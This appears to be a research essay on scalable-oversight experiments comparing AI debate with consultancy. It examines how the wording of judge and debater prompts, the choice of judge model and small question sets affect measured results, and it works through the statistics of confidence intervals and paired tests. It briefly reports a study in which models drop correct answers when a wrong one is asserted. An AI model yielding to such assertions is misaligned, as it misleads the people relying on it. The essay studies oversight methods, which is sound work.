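Tuning can also fit a prompt too closely to the questions or the judge used along the way. Khan and colleagues compared their debater prompts on 291 questions and ran their large comparison with model judges on 400 others, so wording that happened to suit only the first set wouldn't raise the final score. GPT-4-Turbo served as judge in both the prompt test and the main results, but debate also beat consultancy on the 400 questions with every other model judge they tried, so the advantage isn't limited to the judge they tuned against. However, both sets consisted of questions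 about science-fiction stories, filtered in the same way, so the results can't show whether the prompts suit anything besides stories.

### Whether the prompt belongs to the protocol

Someone defending these experiments could object that the prompts are part of the protocol, not a confound. Models don't debate until someone instructs them to, so a debate protocol consists of its rules and the prompts that make models follow them. If a consultant's instructions put more weight on winning, that emphasis is part of what consultancy means in that experiment. On this view, the researchers compared two protocols, prompts included, and found that one did better.

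This is correct if the claim is about the packages. A company choosing between two finished oversight tools, with fixed prompts and models, needs to know which gives more accurate verdicts on its questions. In the invented example, the company would gain 11 points by choosing debate with the clear prompt over consultancy with the plain one. Seven of those points come from the prompt, but that doesn't affect the choice.

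The objection fails when the claim is about debate in general. Khan and colleagues conclude that debate is "a promising approach for scalable oversight". A reader who acts on that conclusion will probably use other models and write new instructions, and so needs to know where the 11 points came from. If 7 of them come from clearer writing, rewriting the consultant's prompt would achieve the same gain without a second debater.

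Some instructions belong to the protocol, and one way to identify them is to ask whether the procedure would still be a debate if they changed. Debaters with no instruction or incentive to answer each other are only writing parallel essays, so debate requires some push towards rebuttal. It doesn't depend on whether the prompt says "quote" or "passage", even though that choice can affect the evidence the judge sees. A ban on conceding is harder to classify, because it helps to preserve the disagreement, but Khan and colleagues' standard debater prompt didn't include one. Researchers could say in advance which instructions they consider essential, and expect any general claim to hold when the others are reworded.

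A more careful version of the objection is that different wording is fair if each protocol gets the prompt that suits it best. This is a reasonable standard, but "best" has two meanings for consultancy. If consultancy stands in for training that rewards convincing answers, the best consultant is the most persuasive one, which tends to produce low judge accuracy. If consultancy is meant as a practical aid to the judge, the best consultant is the one that leads to the most correct verdicts. With the same model, debate could have a large advantage over consultancy under one standard and a small one under the other.

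In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy with assigned sides a weak baseline, since the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Improving the prompt's style wouldn't change that, because the assignment of sides is a rule of the protocol and therefore part of what the experiment compares. The result supports a claim about debate against this kind of consultancy, but it is weaker evidence about debate against the advice an AI would normally give.

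It is also reasonable to expect training to make some of the wording irrelevant, as it did for the two differently prompted critics in the 2026 study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. But that expectation doesn't justify a general claim based on an inference-only experiment.

### The reply that every experiment has biases

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) summarises the team's work, including the experiments by Kenton and colleagues. In the comments, a reader named Nasir asked whether the models might have seen the test questions during pretraining, when they learn from large amounts of text. A team member replied that this would affect all the methods, "hopefully to similar extents", and argued that the effect could not be large because no method came close to 100% accuracy. The team member said prompts were probably a bigger source of bias,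 but added that nearly any empirical paper can be criticised for biases introduced by its setup.

Every debate experiment has to use some prompt, so the mere possibility that a different prompt would change the result isn't enough to dismiss an experiment. But knowing that all experiments have biases doesn't tell us how large the bias is in a particular one. A 2-point bias would leave a 10-point protocol effect mostly intact, but a 15-point bias would not.

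The first part of the reply was more useful because it gave a reason to think that leaked questions mattered little. Still, leakage doesn't necessarily raise accuracy equally under every protocol. Suppose a judge already knows the answers to 20% of the questions and gets them right under every protocol. If debate raises accuracy by 10 points on the rest, the measured effect is 0.80 × 10, or 8 points. Leakage of this kind shrinks the effect in proportion to the share of known answers and can't reverse it. Nobody in the discussion gave a comparable estimate for prompts.

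Nasir suggested rerunning the experiments with models of different sizes. This approach assumes that a large model with a poor prompt does at least as well as a smaller model with an excellent one, so the larger model's results would give an upper limit on what better prompting could achieve with the smaller model.

The assumption that a larger model can stand in for a better prompt is doubtful. A larger model told to defend a false answer may still concede, while a smaller one with a better prompt keeps arguing. "Does better" is also ambiguous for consultants, since consultants with higher win rates make the judge less accurate. A prompt's effect also depends on the model, since some edits that helped Claude models failed on GPT models. Rewriting the prompt and running the same models again would test the prompt's effect more directly.

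Many papers caution that their results may depend on the prompts. That is true of every inference-only experiment, and it gives the reader no reason to raise or lower the estimate. Such a caution is informative when it gives the direction of the likely bias and its rough size.

In one caveat, Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers' tuning of the judge models favours direct question answering over debate. Benchmarks and users usually pose direct questions, whereas models have probably had little practice at judging debates. If so, the experiment underestimates debate relative to direct question answering. This bias then couldn't explain the positive results on tasks with a hidden article, and the weak results on other tasks would be weaker evidence against debate. The caveat doesn't include an estimate of the bias's size, so we can't tell whether removing it would turn a weak result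 into a strong one.

A complete caveat about the honesty line might read (with invented numbers): "Only the consultant's prompt contains this line, which probably makes false arguments more convincing, exaggerating debate's advantage. Removing it on 200 of the questions raised consultancy accuracy by 3 points, so without it the 10-point gap would probably be closer to 7." Readers can use this caveat to correct the result, and anyone who doubts the correction knows which line to change and what to measure.

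### Inherited prompts

Reusing an earlier study's prompts makes results easier to compare, because any difference in results is less likely to come from the wording. Kenton and colleagues did this, keeping most of the wording of Khan and colleagues' prompts.

The drawback is that any bias in the original wording carries over. If the honesty line in the consultant prompt lowers consultancy accuracy, it may have done so on all nine of Kenton and colleagues' tasks as well as on the original stories. Debate beat assigned-side consultancy on all nine, which is good evidence that the advantage isn't limited to one kind of question. It is much weaker evidence that the advantage would hold under a differently worded consultant prompt, because the prompts for the nine tasks share most of their wording.

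Inherited wording may also suit a new setting poorly, so a weaker result on mathematics or logic could reflect the instructions as well as the harder task or the different model. To keep results comparable and also check for inherited bias, researchers can test both protocols with the old prompts and again with new, independently written ones. A later section describes this crossed design.

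## How far rewording has moved debate results

Elasky and colleagues compared prompts in a real experiment, whereas the previous section's comparison of plain and clear prompts used invented numbers. They shortened the judge's instructions, kept every argument the same, and found that debate's advantage over consultancy roughly halved. The edit changed the judge's task as well as the wording, and it did not change the debaters' instructions.

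### Four instructions removed from a judge prompt

The test used about 975 competitive-programming problems. Qwen3.5-122B, a model with 122 billion parameters, proposed and defended the solutions, and in debate a second copy acted as the critic. Consultancy had no critic. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, was the judge. The original judge prompt contained four blocks of instructions, which told the judge to:

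- trace the code through an example before ruling
- treat the proposer's defence of its own solution as biased
- find a specific input on which the code fails before ruling it incorrect
- lean towards "correct" when in doubt

The researchers removed all four blocks, cutting 131 lines and adding 5, and had the judge rule again on the same transcripts. They also ran both prompts with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, so that the judge was as large as the debaters. The scores are macro-F1:

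| Judge | Judge prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Smaller | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| Larger | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Larger | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

(Two of the gaps differ by 0.001 from the result of subtracting the scores, because of rounding.)

With the smaller judge, debate's lead over consultancy was 0.140 under the original prompt (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.178) and 0.073 under the simpler one (0.045 to 0.103). The interaction between protocol and prompt is therefore −0.067. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

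With the larger judge, the gap was 0.033 under the original prompt, which is statistically significant, and 0.019 under the simpler one, which is not. A team would therefore have reported a benefit with the original prompt but none with the simpler one, even though the difference between the two gaps (an interaction of −0.014) is small enough to be noise. In a shorter format, where the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution plus the critic's opening verdict, the simpler prompt reduced the gap from 0.185 to 0.101 with the smaller judge but raised it from 0.046 to 0.057 with the larger.

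Switching to the larger judge narrowed the gap between debate and consultancy more than simplifying the prompt did. It reduced the gap by 0.107 under the original prompt and by 0.054 under the simpler one. The effects of the two changes overlap because each brings consultancy closer to debate, which leaves a smaller gap for the other to reduce.

Elasky and colleagues treat the gap of 0.073 as the "prompt-robust estimate" for these models. It is the safer figure to quote because it is the lower of the two, but it comes from one alternative prompt, which the researchers wrote after reading failures on the same problems. A third prompt could produce a gap below 0.073 or above 0.140.

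### Why consultancy rose and debate did not

The researchers expected the simpler prompt to help debate because they had read debates in which the judge invented a fault and rejected a solution that both debaters had correctly endorsed. In one, the judge claimed that a line of code would overwrite the last item in a list, but the line above it prevented that, and the code passed all ten hidden tests. The instruction to trace an example seemed to lead the judge to find bugs that weren't there. Removing it and the other three instructions raised the debate score by only 0.014, which is within sampling noise, while the consultancy score rose by 0.082.

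Elasky and colleagues suggest that the original prompt made the smaller judge too likely to overrule correct solutions when it heard from the proposer alone. A judge told to distrust the proposer and build its own case has nobody to point out mistakes in that case. A larger judge makes fewer such mistakes, so the instructions harm its verdicts less.

Their published error rates suggest that this explains less than half of the rise. About 74 of every 100 proposed solutions were correct. After consultancy with the original prompt, the smaller judge wrongly rejected 3.5 of those and wrongly accepted 16 of the 26 bad ones. Suppose the simpler prompt had stopped every wrong rejection and changed nothing else. The two F1 scores would then be

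F1 for "correct" = 2 × 73.7 / (89.7 + 73.7) = 0.90

F1 for "incorrect" = 2 × 10.3 / (10.3 + 26.3) = 0.56

and macro-F1 would be about 0.73. The measured score was 0.774, so the judge must also have caught more of the bad solutions.

Two of the deleted blocks, the demand for a specific failing input and the advice to lean towards "correct", could account for that because both favour the proposer, although Elasky and colleagues describe the four blocks together as sceptical. A judge that suspects a bug but can't construct an example of it would have to let the solution through. Since the researchers removed all four blocks at once, the experiment can't show which of them caused the harm.

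The transcripts help to explain why the debate results barely changed. A general instruction about how to check matters less when the judge has a specific claim to test. One problem was to find a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposed code accepted any total of at least n for a tree with n nodes, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When the judge saw only the solution, it traced the three sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the code because they all worked. It had followed the instruction to check an example, but none of its examples exposed the bug. When the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge worked through a three-node tree and found the bug.

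Debate scores also had little room to rise. The critic's own verdicts on these solutions score about 0.86 in macro-F1, judging by the published error rates, and the judge scored between 0.83 and 0.85 after debate. The judge was largely adopting the critic's verdicts, and the critic's speeches were the same under both judge prompts. If this reading is right, the debate score was steady because it depended on the critic, and rewording the critic's prompt, which Elasky and colleagues did not test, might change it much more.

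Across the four combinations of judge and prompt, the debate score varied by 0.014 and the consultancy score by 0.128. A supporter of debate could count this steadiness as a benefit, because someone who doesn't know which judge prompt is best would lose less by choosing a bad one under debate. That argument is fair for these models but fails for the other pair the researchers tested.

### The same edit with a different judge

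Elasky and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same programming problems with gpt-oss-120B as debater and gpt-oss-20B as judge. The simpler prompt lowered this judge's macro-F1 by 0.055 in debate and by 0.024 in consultancy, though the second drop could be noise. Debate's advantage over consultancy went from 0.014 to −0.016, and neither figure differs detectably from zero.

Part of the drop came from malformed verdicts, which lower the score even when the judge has reached the right conclusion. The judge had to give its verdict in JSON, a format that a program can read. More than 99% of its debate verdicts were readable with the original prompt, but only 87% were with the simpler one. The deleted blocks were meant to guide the judge's reasoning, but they had apparently been helping this judge format its answer.

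The same edit therefore helped a Qwen judge and hurt a gpt-oss judge, so neither prompt is better for both. If an experimenter tuned the judge prompt on one model family and then compared families, the results would reflect the tuning as well as differences between the judges.

There is also limited evidence on whether debate still helps with the simpler prompt. Debate had helped with three of the five pairs of models under the original prompt, but the researchers reran only one of those three with the simpler one. The two pairs they did not rerun worked on logic puzzles.

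A bigger change to a judge's instructions can alter many verdicts without creating a difference between the protocols. In 2026, Carro and colleagues compared debate with consultancy using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, with and without an added system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task). Without it, the judge usually began with the right answer and both protocols did some harm. In consultancy, 11.5% of verdicts switched from true to false and 3.7% from false to true.

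With the system prompt, verdicts moved differently in two groups of judges, which the researchers call "grounded" and "erroneous". When GPT-5.2 was the judge, 13.1% of verdicts in the grounded group switched from false to true and none switched the other way. In the erroneous group, 14.1% switched from true to false. Yet with Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy did not differ detectably between debate and consultancy in either setting. A prompt's effect on verdicts is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the comparison between debate and consultancy.

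### Step-by-step reasoning, examples and turn order

The main evidence that setup matters little comes from the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. They changed one feature of their experiments at a time and looked for a difference in judge accuracy, using 128 questions from each task. Most of the changes made no detectable difference:

| Change | What it alters | Effect on judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
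| Judge reasons step by step before answering | Instruction to the judge | Lower, or no significant change |
| Judge sees six worked examples | Content of the judge prompt | No significant improvement |
| Debaters take turns instead of writing at the same time | Rule of the debate | No significant difference |
| One round instead of three | Length of the debate or consultancy | No significant effect |
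| One candidate argument instead of the best of four | How debaters produce arguments | No substantial reduction |
| Each question appears with its answers in both orders | Presentation | No significant difference |

None of these changes is strictly a rewording, which would change the instructions but not the task. Asking the judge for step-by-step reasoning comes closest because it changes the judge's instructions, but it also adds to the judge's task. Worked examples add information. Turn order and the number of rounds are rules of the protocol, however they are phrased.

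The results therefore don't contradict those of Elasky and colleagues, who removed kinds of instructions that Kenton and colleagues never varied. The two experiments are similar on only one point, and there they partly agree. Kenton and colleagues were surprised that step-by-step reasoning tended to hurt, and suggested that weak judges rely on their own reasoning and ignore better reasoning from the debaters. Elasky and colleagues found that their smaller judge did better in consultancy without an instruction to work through an example, though they removed other instructions at the same time.

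A lack of significance is also compatible with modest effects. If six worked examples raised accuracy by 2 points, a test on this many questions could easily miss it. The ablations are good evidence against large effects from these particular features, but they can't show that the result would stay the same if the judge prompt set different standards of proof or the debater prompt described the goal differently.

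### The missing test of debater wording

All the shifts described so far come from changing the judge's prompt or the format. To measure the effect of debater wording, researchers would have to reword the debaters' instructions, generate new arguments on the same questions, and compare the protocol effect before and after, with the judge's prompt fixed. Khan, Kenton, Carro, Elasky and their colleagues did not run this test. Khan and colleagues came closest when they ran tournaments between debater prompts, as did Kenton and colleagues when they changed "quote" to "passage", but neither team reported the protocol effect under each wording.

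In research on multi-agent debate, several models usually discuss a question to improve their own answers, often with a majority vote in place of a judge. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested six factors on logic games, changing one at a time from a default setup. The factors include features of the format, such as the number of agents and the mix of models in the team.

Debater prompts can differ widely even when the debates are set up in similar ways. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), two debaters defend assigned answers about whether a model's response contains an error, and a judge decides, much as in the experiments on stories. Khan and colleagues told debaters to persuade the judge, but this paper's prompt describes the job as "collaborative truth-seeking" and tells debaters to look for decisive errors on either side and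 adopt their opponent's valid points.

In the lighthouse story, the persuasive prompt would push the debater assigned the lamp oil answer to explain away the cans still in the storeroom, while the collaborative prompt would invite it to concede that they count against its answer. The collaborative prompt should therefore produce more self-defeating arguments and so raise judge accuracy. It might also lead the other debater to give more honest evidence. Running both prompts on the same questions would show how much of debate's measured benefit depends on the prompt, and counting concessions separately would show how much of the change came from them.

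A test like this would need to distinguish what debaters concede from how politely they argue. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), a study of debate over survey opinions, a model rates how far each reply agrees with the other agent's central position and is instructed to ignore politeness, assigned roles and forceful language. The same kind of rating could show whether a reworded debater prompt had changed the debaters' positions or only their tone.

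### Prompt sensitivity outside debate

Without direct measurements for debaters, the nearest evidence comes from language models doing other tasks. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) measured one effect under three sets of wording, which makes the study a useful example for debate research. They gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions in six African languages. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent a follow-up message in English that presented a wrong answer as either possible or correct. The effect was how much more often the model switched to the wrong answer when the message presented it as correct rather than possible.

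The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording:

| Wrong answer as a possibility | Wrong answer as correct | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Candidate answer: X" | "Correct answer: X" | 42.5 points |
| "A possible answer is X" | "The correct answer is X" | 28.5 points |
| "Consider X as the candidate answer" | "Treat X as the correct answer" | 20.1 points |

All three effects are positive, so a researcher using any one of these wordings would have reached the same conclusion about direction, but the estimates of size differ by a factor of two. The average is 30.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.4 to 32.3 if only the choice of questions adds uncertainty. When Awuni and colleagues also allowed for the choice among the three wordings, the interval widened to 20.7 to 42.0. Three wordings are too few to represent all possible ones, but the comparison shows that the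 narrower interval greatly understates the uncertainty about assertive messages in general.

The three pairs are not perfect paraphrases. "Correct answer: X" looks like a line from an answer key, while "Treat X as the correct answer" is an order. Debate prompts have the same problem, since "persuade the judge" and "make the strongest case" could both describe a debater's job even though they are slightly different tasks.

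The researchers also found that telling the model to verify the question independently can change the effect they were measuring. On average, this instruction reduced the rate at which models chose the named answer from 54.1% to 26.8% when the message called it a possibility, but only from 74.7% to 67.0% when the message called it correct. An instruction that researchers might add to a judge prompt as a harmless precaution therefore doubled the effect of assertion, from about 20 points to 40.

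In the most extreme case, Awuni and colleagues paraphrased a message in Twi, and the share of wrong answers Qwen3-8B accepted fell from 70.8% to 4.2%, or from 34 of 48 questions to 2. This is one model in one language, and the paper's other comparisons show much smaller shifts, so the result is weak evidence of how much rewording usually matters.

### How much of the sensitivity is a scoring artefact

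Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have exaggerated prompt sensitivity by scoring answers badly. Many tests require an answer in an exact format or compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. Such a test may mark a right answer wrong if a new prompt leads the model to phrase it differently.

Researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks under 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers by conventional methods and by having another model decide whether each answer matched the right one. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when scored by probabilities, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 28 points. When another model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Conventional scoring was also stable for mathematics,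 where the software could recognise equivalent expressions.

This explanation fits part of the gpt-oss result, where the simpler prompt produced verdicts that a program couldn't read. Better parsing might recover some of that loss. The explanation fits the Qwen result less well, since malformed verdicts would have to be common in consultancy under the original prompt and rare in debate. It also wouldn't account for a debater prompt that changed which evidence reached the judge, because the arguments themselves would be different and no scoring method could remove the effect.

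Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of 300 questions, each answered under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, while at least one template changed the outcome for the other 27%. These changes largely cancelled out in the averages.

The remedy proposed by Hua and colleagues relies on a model as judge, and judges can be sensitive too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 model judges on 880 items. Each judge saw an item under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and also saw each wording twice. The repeats matter because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers calculated

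cost of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

so a negative number means that rewording changed verdicts more often than chance variation did.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The average drop was 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true, 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, only the first two drops were clearly larger than the 2-point threshold the researchers had set for an effect that matters in practice.

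A debate judge usually chooses between two answers, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide. They also limit how far rewording could have moved accuracy, because a judge's accuracy can't change by more than the share of verdicts that change. Llama 4 Scout gave the same verdict under both wordings on 84.6% of the paired responses, so its accuracy could have shifted by at most about 15 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on 96.9%, which limits the shift to about 3 points. The actual shifts could be close to zero if about as many verdicts became right as became wrong.

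These limits apply to small changes in a judge's instructions. Removing four blocks of guidance is a larger change, which may be why the Qwen judge's consultancy score moved as much as it did. Bellibatlu and colleagues also had no independent check that their paired wordings meant exactly the same thing, so some of the measured effect may reflect differences in meaning.

### Whether newer models are steadier

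Older debate results would exaggerate the problem of prompt sensitivity if newer models were less sensitive, but the evidence for that is mixed. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 1.6 points on factual statements and 6.2 on coherence after rewording. But Llama 4 Scout lost 10.2 and 33.0 points, more than the older Llama 3.3 70B, which lost 4.8 and 22.0. Claude Opus 4.7 still lost 18.0 points on coherence. These models differ in size and training as well as age, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of being newer.

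Stronger models may react more to wording because they follow instructions more closely. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 prompts on ten models that answer questions about images and video. Accuracy moved by up to 15%, and the two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were more sensitive than the open ones. However, some of the prompts went beyond rewording. One told the model to act as a careless student who overlooks details, and a model that follows that instruction should do worse.

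Rewording a prompt can also affect some late-2025 models far more than others. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene measurements and asked for the top 20 genes, using two similar prompts. The overlap score (the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude, equivalent to about 17, 3 and 20 shared genes. Each model gave nearly identical lists when the same prompt was repeated, so random variation doesn't explain the differences.

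One prompt stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so Gemini 3 may have been following its instructions more faithfully than Claude. In a study of three small models, *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that a change of emphasis can alter both the evidence a model selects and the answer it gives. A debater prompt that stresses quotations over rebuttal could do the same.

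Consistent results can also be wrong. In Riasat's other tests, Claude returned the same genes on every run, and none of them matched the reference analysis. A debate judge could likewise give the same verdicts under every prompt because it was ignoring the arguments.

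## How much a small set of questions can show

Even if every prompt stays the same, a judge's accuracy on one set of questions will differ from its accuracy on another set of the same kind, because one set will happen to contain more easy questions. The difference is likely to be larger with fewer questions. In debate experiments, the resulting uncertainty about a single accuracy score ranges from about 3 to about 30 percentage points.

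### The margin around one accuracy score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Researchers want to know the accuracy on the whole pool but can only measure it on the sample. The standard error is the typical distance between the two. If each answer is simply right or wrong, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

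where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of p gives a 95% confidence interval. If researchers drew many sets of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the accuracy on the whole pool.

Suppose a judge is right on 75% of 128 questions. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 128), or 3.8 points, and the margin is 1.96 times that, or 7.5 points. The interval therefore runs from 67.5% to 82.5%. At the same accuracy, the margin varies widely across the question sets in debate research:

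| Questions | Where researchers used this number | 95% margin at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A judge test in the 2024 course project on algebra | 30 points |
| 47 | Khan and colleagues' final test with human judges | 12 points |
| 128 | Each task in the 2024 setup checks by Kenton and colleagues | 7.5 points |
| 400 | Khan and colleagues' large comparison with model judges | 4.2 points |
| 976 | Elasky and colleagues' programming problems | 2.7 points |

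The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

The margin of error can depend on the number of questions as well as the number of judgements. In their final test, Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgements on 47 questions. Suppose 200 of those judgements came from one protocol, and 75% of them were right. Treating them as answers to 200 separate questions gives a margin of error of 6 percentage points, while counting only the 47 questions gives 12. The right figure lies in between, and it is closer to 12 if different people tend to get the same questions wrong.

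How much a small set of questions can show also depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population have larger intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the fixed set but not for the wider population. A claim about how people judged those 47 debates concerns the fixed set, while a claim that debate helps people answer questions about stories concerns the wider population.

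Questions can also come in groups, such as several about the same passage. A passage that confuses the debaters may distort the results for all its questions, so ten questions about one story provide less information than ten questions about ten stories. Miller recalculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and found that allowing for the groups made it three times as large. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem in their human trials by using each story only once.

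### When there are only a few questions

The formula doesn't work for very small samples. If a judge is right on 6 of 8 questions, the interval runs from 45% to 105%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the judge is right on all 8, the standard error is zero, which would mean the judge could never make a mistake.

Both errors come from the normal approximation, which assumes that scores from repeated samples would follow a bell curve. This is close to true for large samples, but with eight questions the score can take only nine values, and their distribution is lopsided when the expected score is near 0% or 100%. The formula also estimates the width of the curve from the same eight answers.

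Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true accuracy. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result that justifies the bell curve.) They simulated 80,000 sets of test results, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

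They recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that possible accuracy rather than from the observed score. It runs from 41% to 93% for 6 right out of 8, and from 68% to 100% for 8 out of 8. The Bayesian method initially treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results, which gives 40% to 93% for 6 out of 8. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an older "exact" method, contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time but is wider than it needs to be.

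Miller recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. They disagree about smaller tests, which include most debate experiments, but the choice of interval often makes little practical difference there. At 75% accuracy on 47 questions, the normal interval is 63% to 87% and the Wilson interval is 61% to 85%. Both are 24 points wide, which is a bigger problem than the difference between them. The choice matters a great deal with 8 questions, or when accuracy is close to 100%.

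### Comparing two protocols

A protocol effect is a difference between two scores, and both are uncertain. In the earlier invented example, the judge was right 75% of the time after debate and 65% after consultancy. Suppose researchers had tested each protocol on its own set of 100 questions. The standard errors are 4.3 and 4.8 points, and the standard error of the difference is

√(4.3² + 4.8²) = 6.4 points

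The margin is 12.6 points, so the 10-point effect is indistinguishable from zero.

If both protocols get the same 100 questions, the precision of the comparison depends on how often the two protocols lead to different results on the same question. Two patterns of results are both consistent with scores of 75% and 65%:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both protocols | 60 | 50 |
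| Right only after debate | 15 | 25 |
| Right only after consultancy | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong under both protocols | 20 | 10 |
| Protocol effect | 10 points | 10 points |
| 95% margin | 8.5 points | 12.2 points |
| McNemar's exact test | p = 0.04 | p = 0.15 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which debate and consultancy disagree. If the two protocols were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. If debate wins 15 of 20 disagreements, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If it wins 25 of 40, the lead is still 10 questions, but a split at least that uneven is more likely to happen by chance.

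Pairing usually narrows the interval because a question that is hard under one protocol tends to be hard under the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the subtraction. The second pattern has almost no shared difficulty, so pairing barely narrows the interval. If the questions that were hard after debate tended to be easy after consultancy, pairing would widen the interval, though the wider interval would be the correct one.

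For the same reason, a smaller effect can be better evidence than a larger one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of helping models answer questions about long videos. Some pairs of methods gave different results on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. With the same number of questions, a 3-point gain between one of these pairs was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain between methods that disagreed more often.

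McNemar's test needs one right-or-wrong result per question under each protocol. Consultancy with assigned sides does not provide this, because each question has two sessions and their average score can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Researchers can instead subtract the two protocols' scores on each question and divide the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of questions, as Miller recommends. This gives the standard error of the average difference.

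Repeating the debates can also reduce noise, since models give different answers on different runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. Two models with scores near 50% would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by about 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging over many runs together lower the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

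Debate results vary from run to run because both the judge and the debaters are inconsistent. Asking the judge to rule several times on one transcript averages out only the judge's inconsistency. If a debater happened to miss the best quotation, the transcript has the same omission at every ruling, so averaging out the debaters' inconsistency requires new debates. Elasky and colleagues removed some of this noise by having the judge rule on the same proposed solution wherever the same model and task appeared under several protocols. Repetition cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

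### From seven out of eight to two

In the 2024 course project, GPT-3.5 judged debates on abstract algebra questions. Its successes fell from 7 out of 8 to 2 out of 8 when its instructions changed from "think about" to "think thoroughly through".

The write-up gives only these totals, and the right test depends on how the project produced them. If the two wordings were tested on different questions, Fisher's exact test applies. Of the 16 attempts, 9 succeeded, and there are 11,440 ways to choose which 9. In 464 of them, the split between the two groups is at least as uneven as 7 to 2. The p-value is therefore 464 / 11,440, or about 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

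More probably, the judge saw the same eight questions under both wordings. McNemar's test then depends on the one question that the judge got wrong with the first wording. If it was also wrong with the second, five questions changed, all for the worse, and

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06

If the judge got that question right with the second wording, six questions changed for the worse and one for the better, and p is 0.13. Neither result is significant. (If the eight attempts were repeated runs on a single question, Fisher's test would be the right one, but the finding would be about that question only.)

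Pairing produces the higher p-value here, but with eight questions, McNemar's test can reach 0.05 only if at least six verdicts change, all in the same direction. No drop smaller than 75 points could have been significant, so the non-significant result doesn't show that the wording was harmless. Wilson intervals for the judge's accuracy run from 53% to 98% with the first wording and from 7% to 59% with the second.

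The write-up offers this pair of wordings as one example of the judge's sensitivity, which suggests that the project tried others. Suppose someone tries ten harmless changes, each with a 4% chance of producing a difference this large by luck. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%

Someone who reports only the largest change will therefore often report a chance result, even without meaning to mislead. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so ten comparisons lower it from 0.05 to 0.005. With eight questions, McNemar's test cannot reach that threshold, because even a fall from 8 out of 8 to none has a p-value of 0.008. Comparing the two wordings again on a hundred new questions would be more useful, and it would need no correction because the researcher would have chosen the comparison in advance.

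Larger experiments have the same problem. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, which involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction for the number of comparisons, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. A debate experiment with four protocols involves six pairs, even if the judge and prompt stay fixed. For comparing more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) proposes a single analysis that accounts for the models answering the same questions, and also recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

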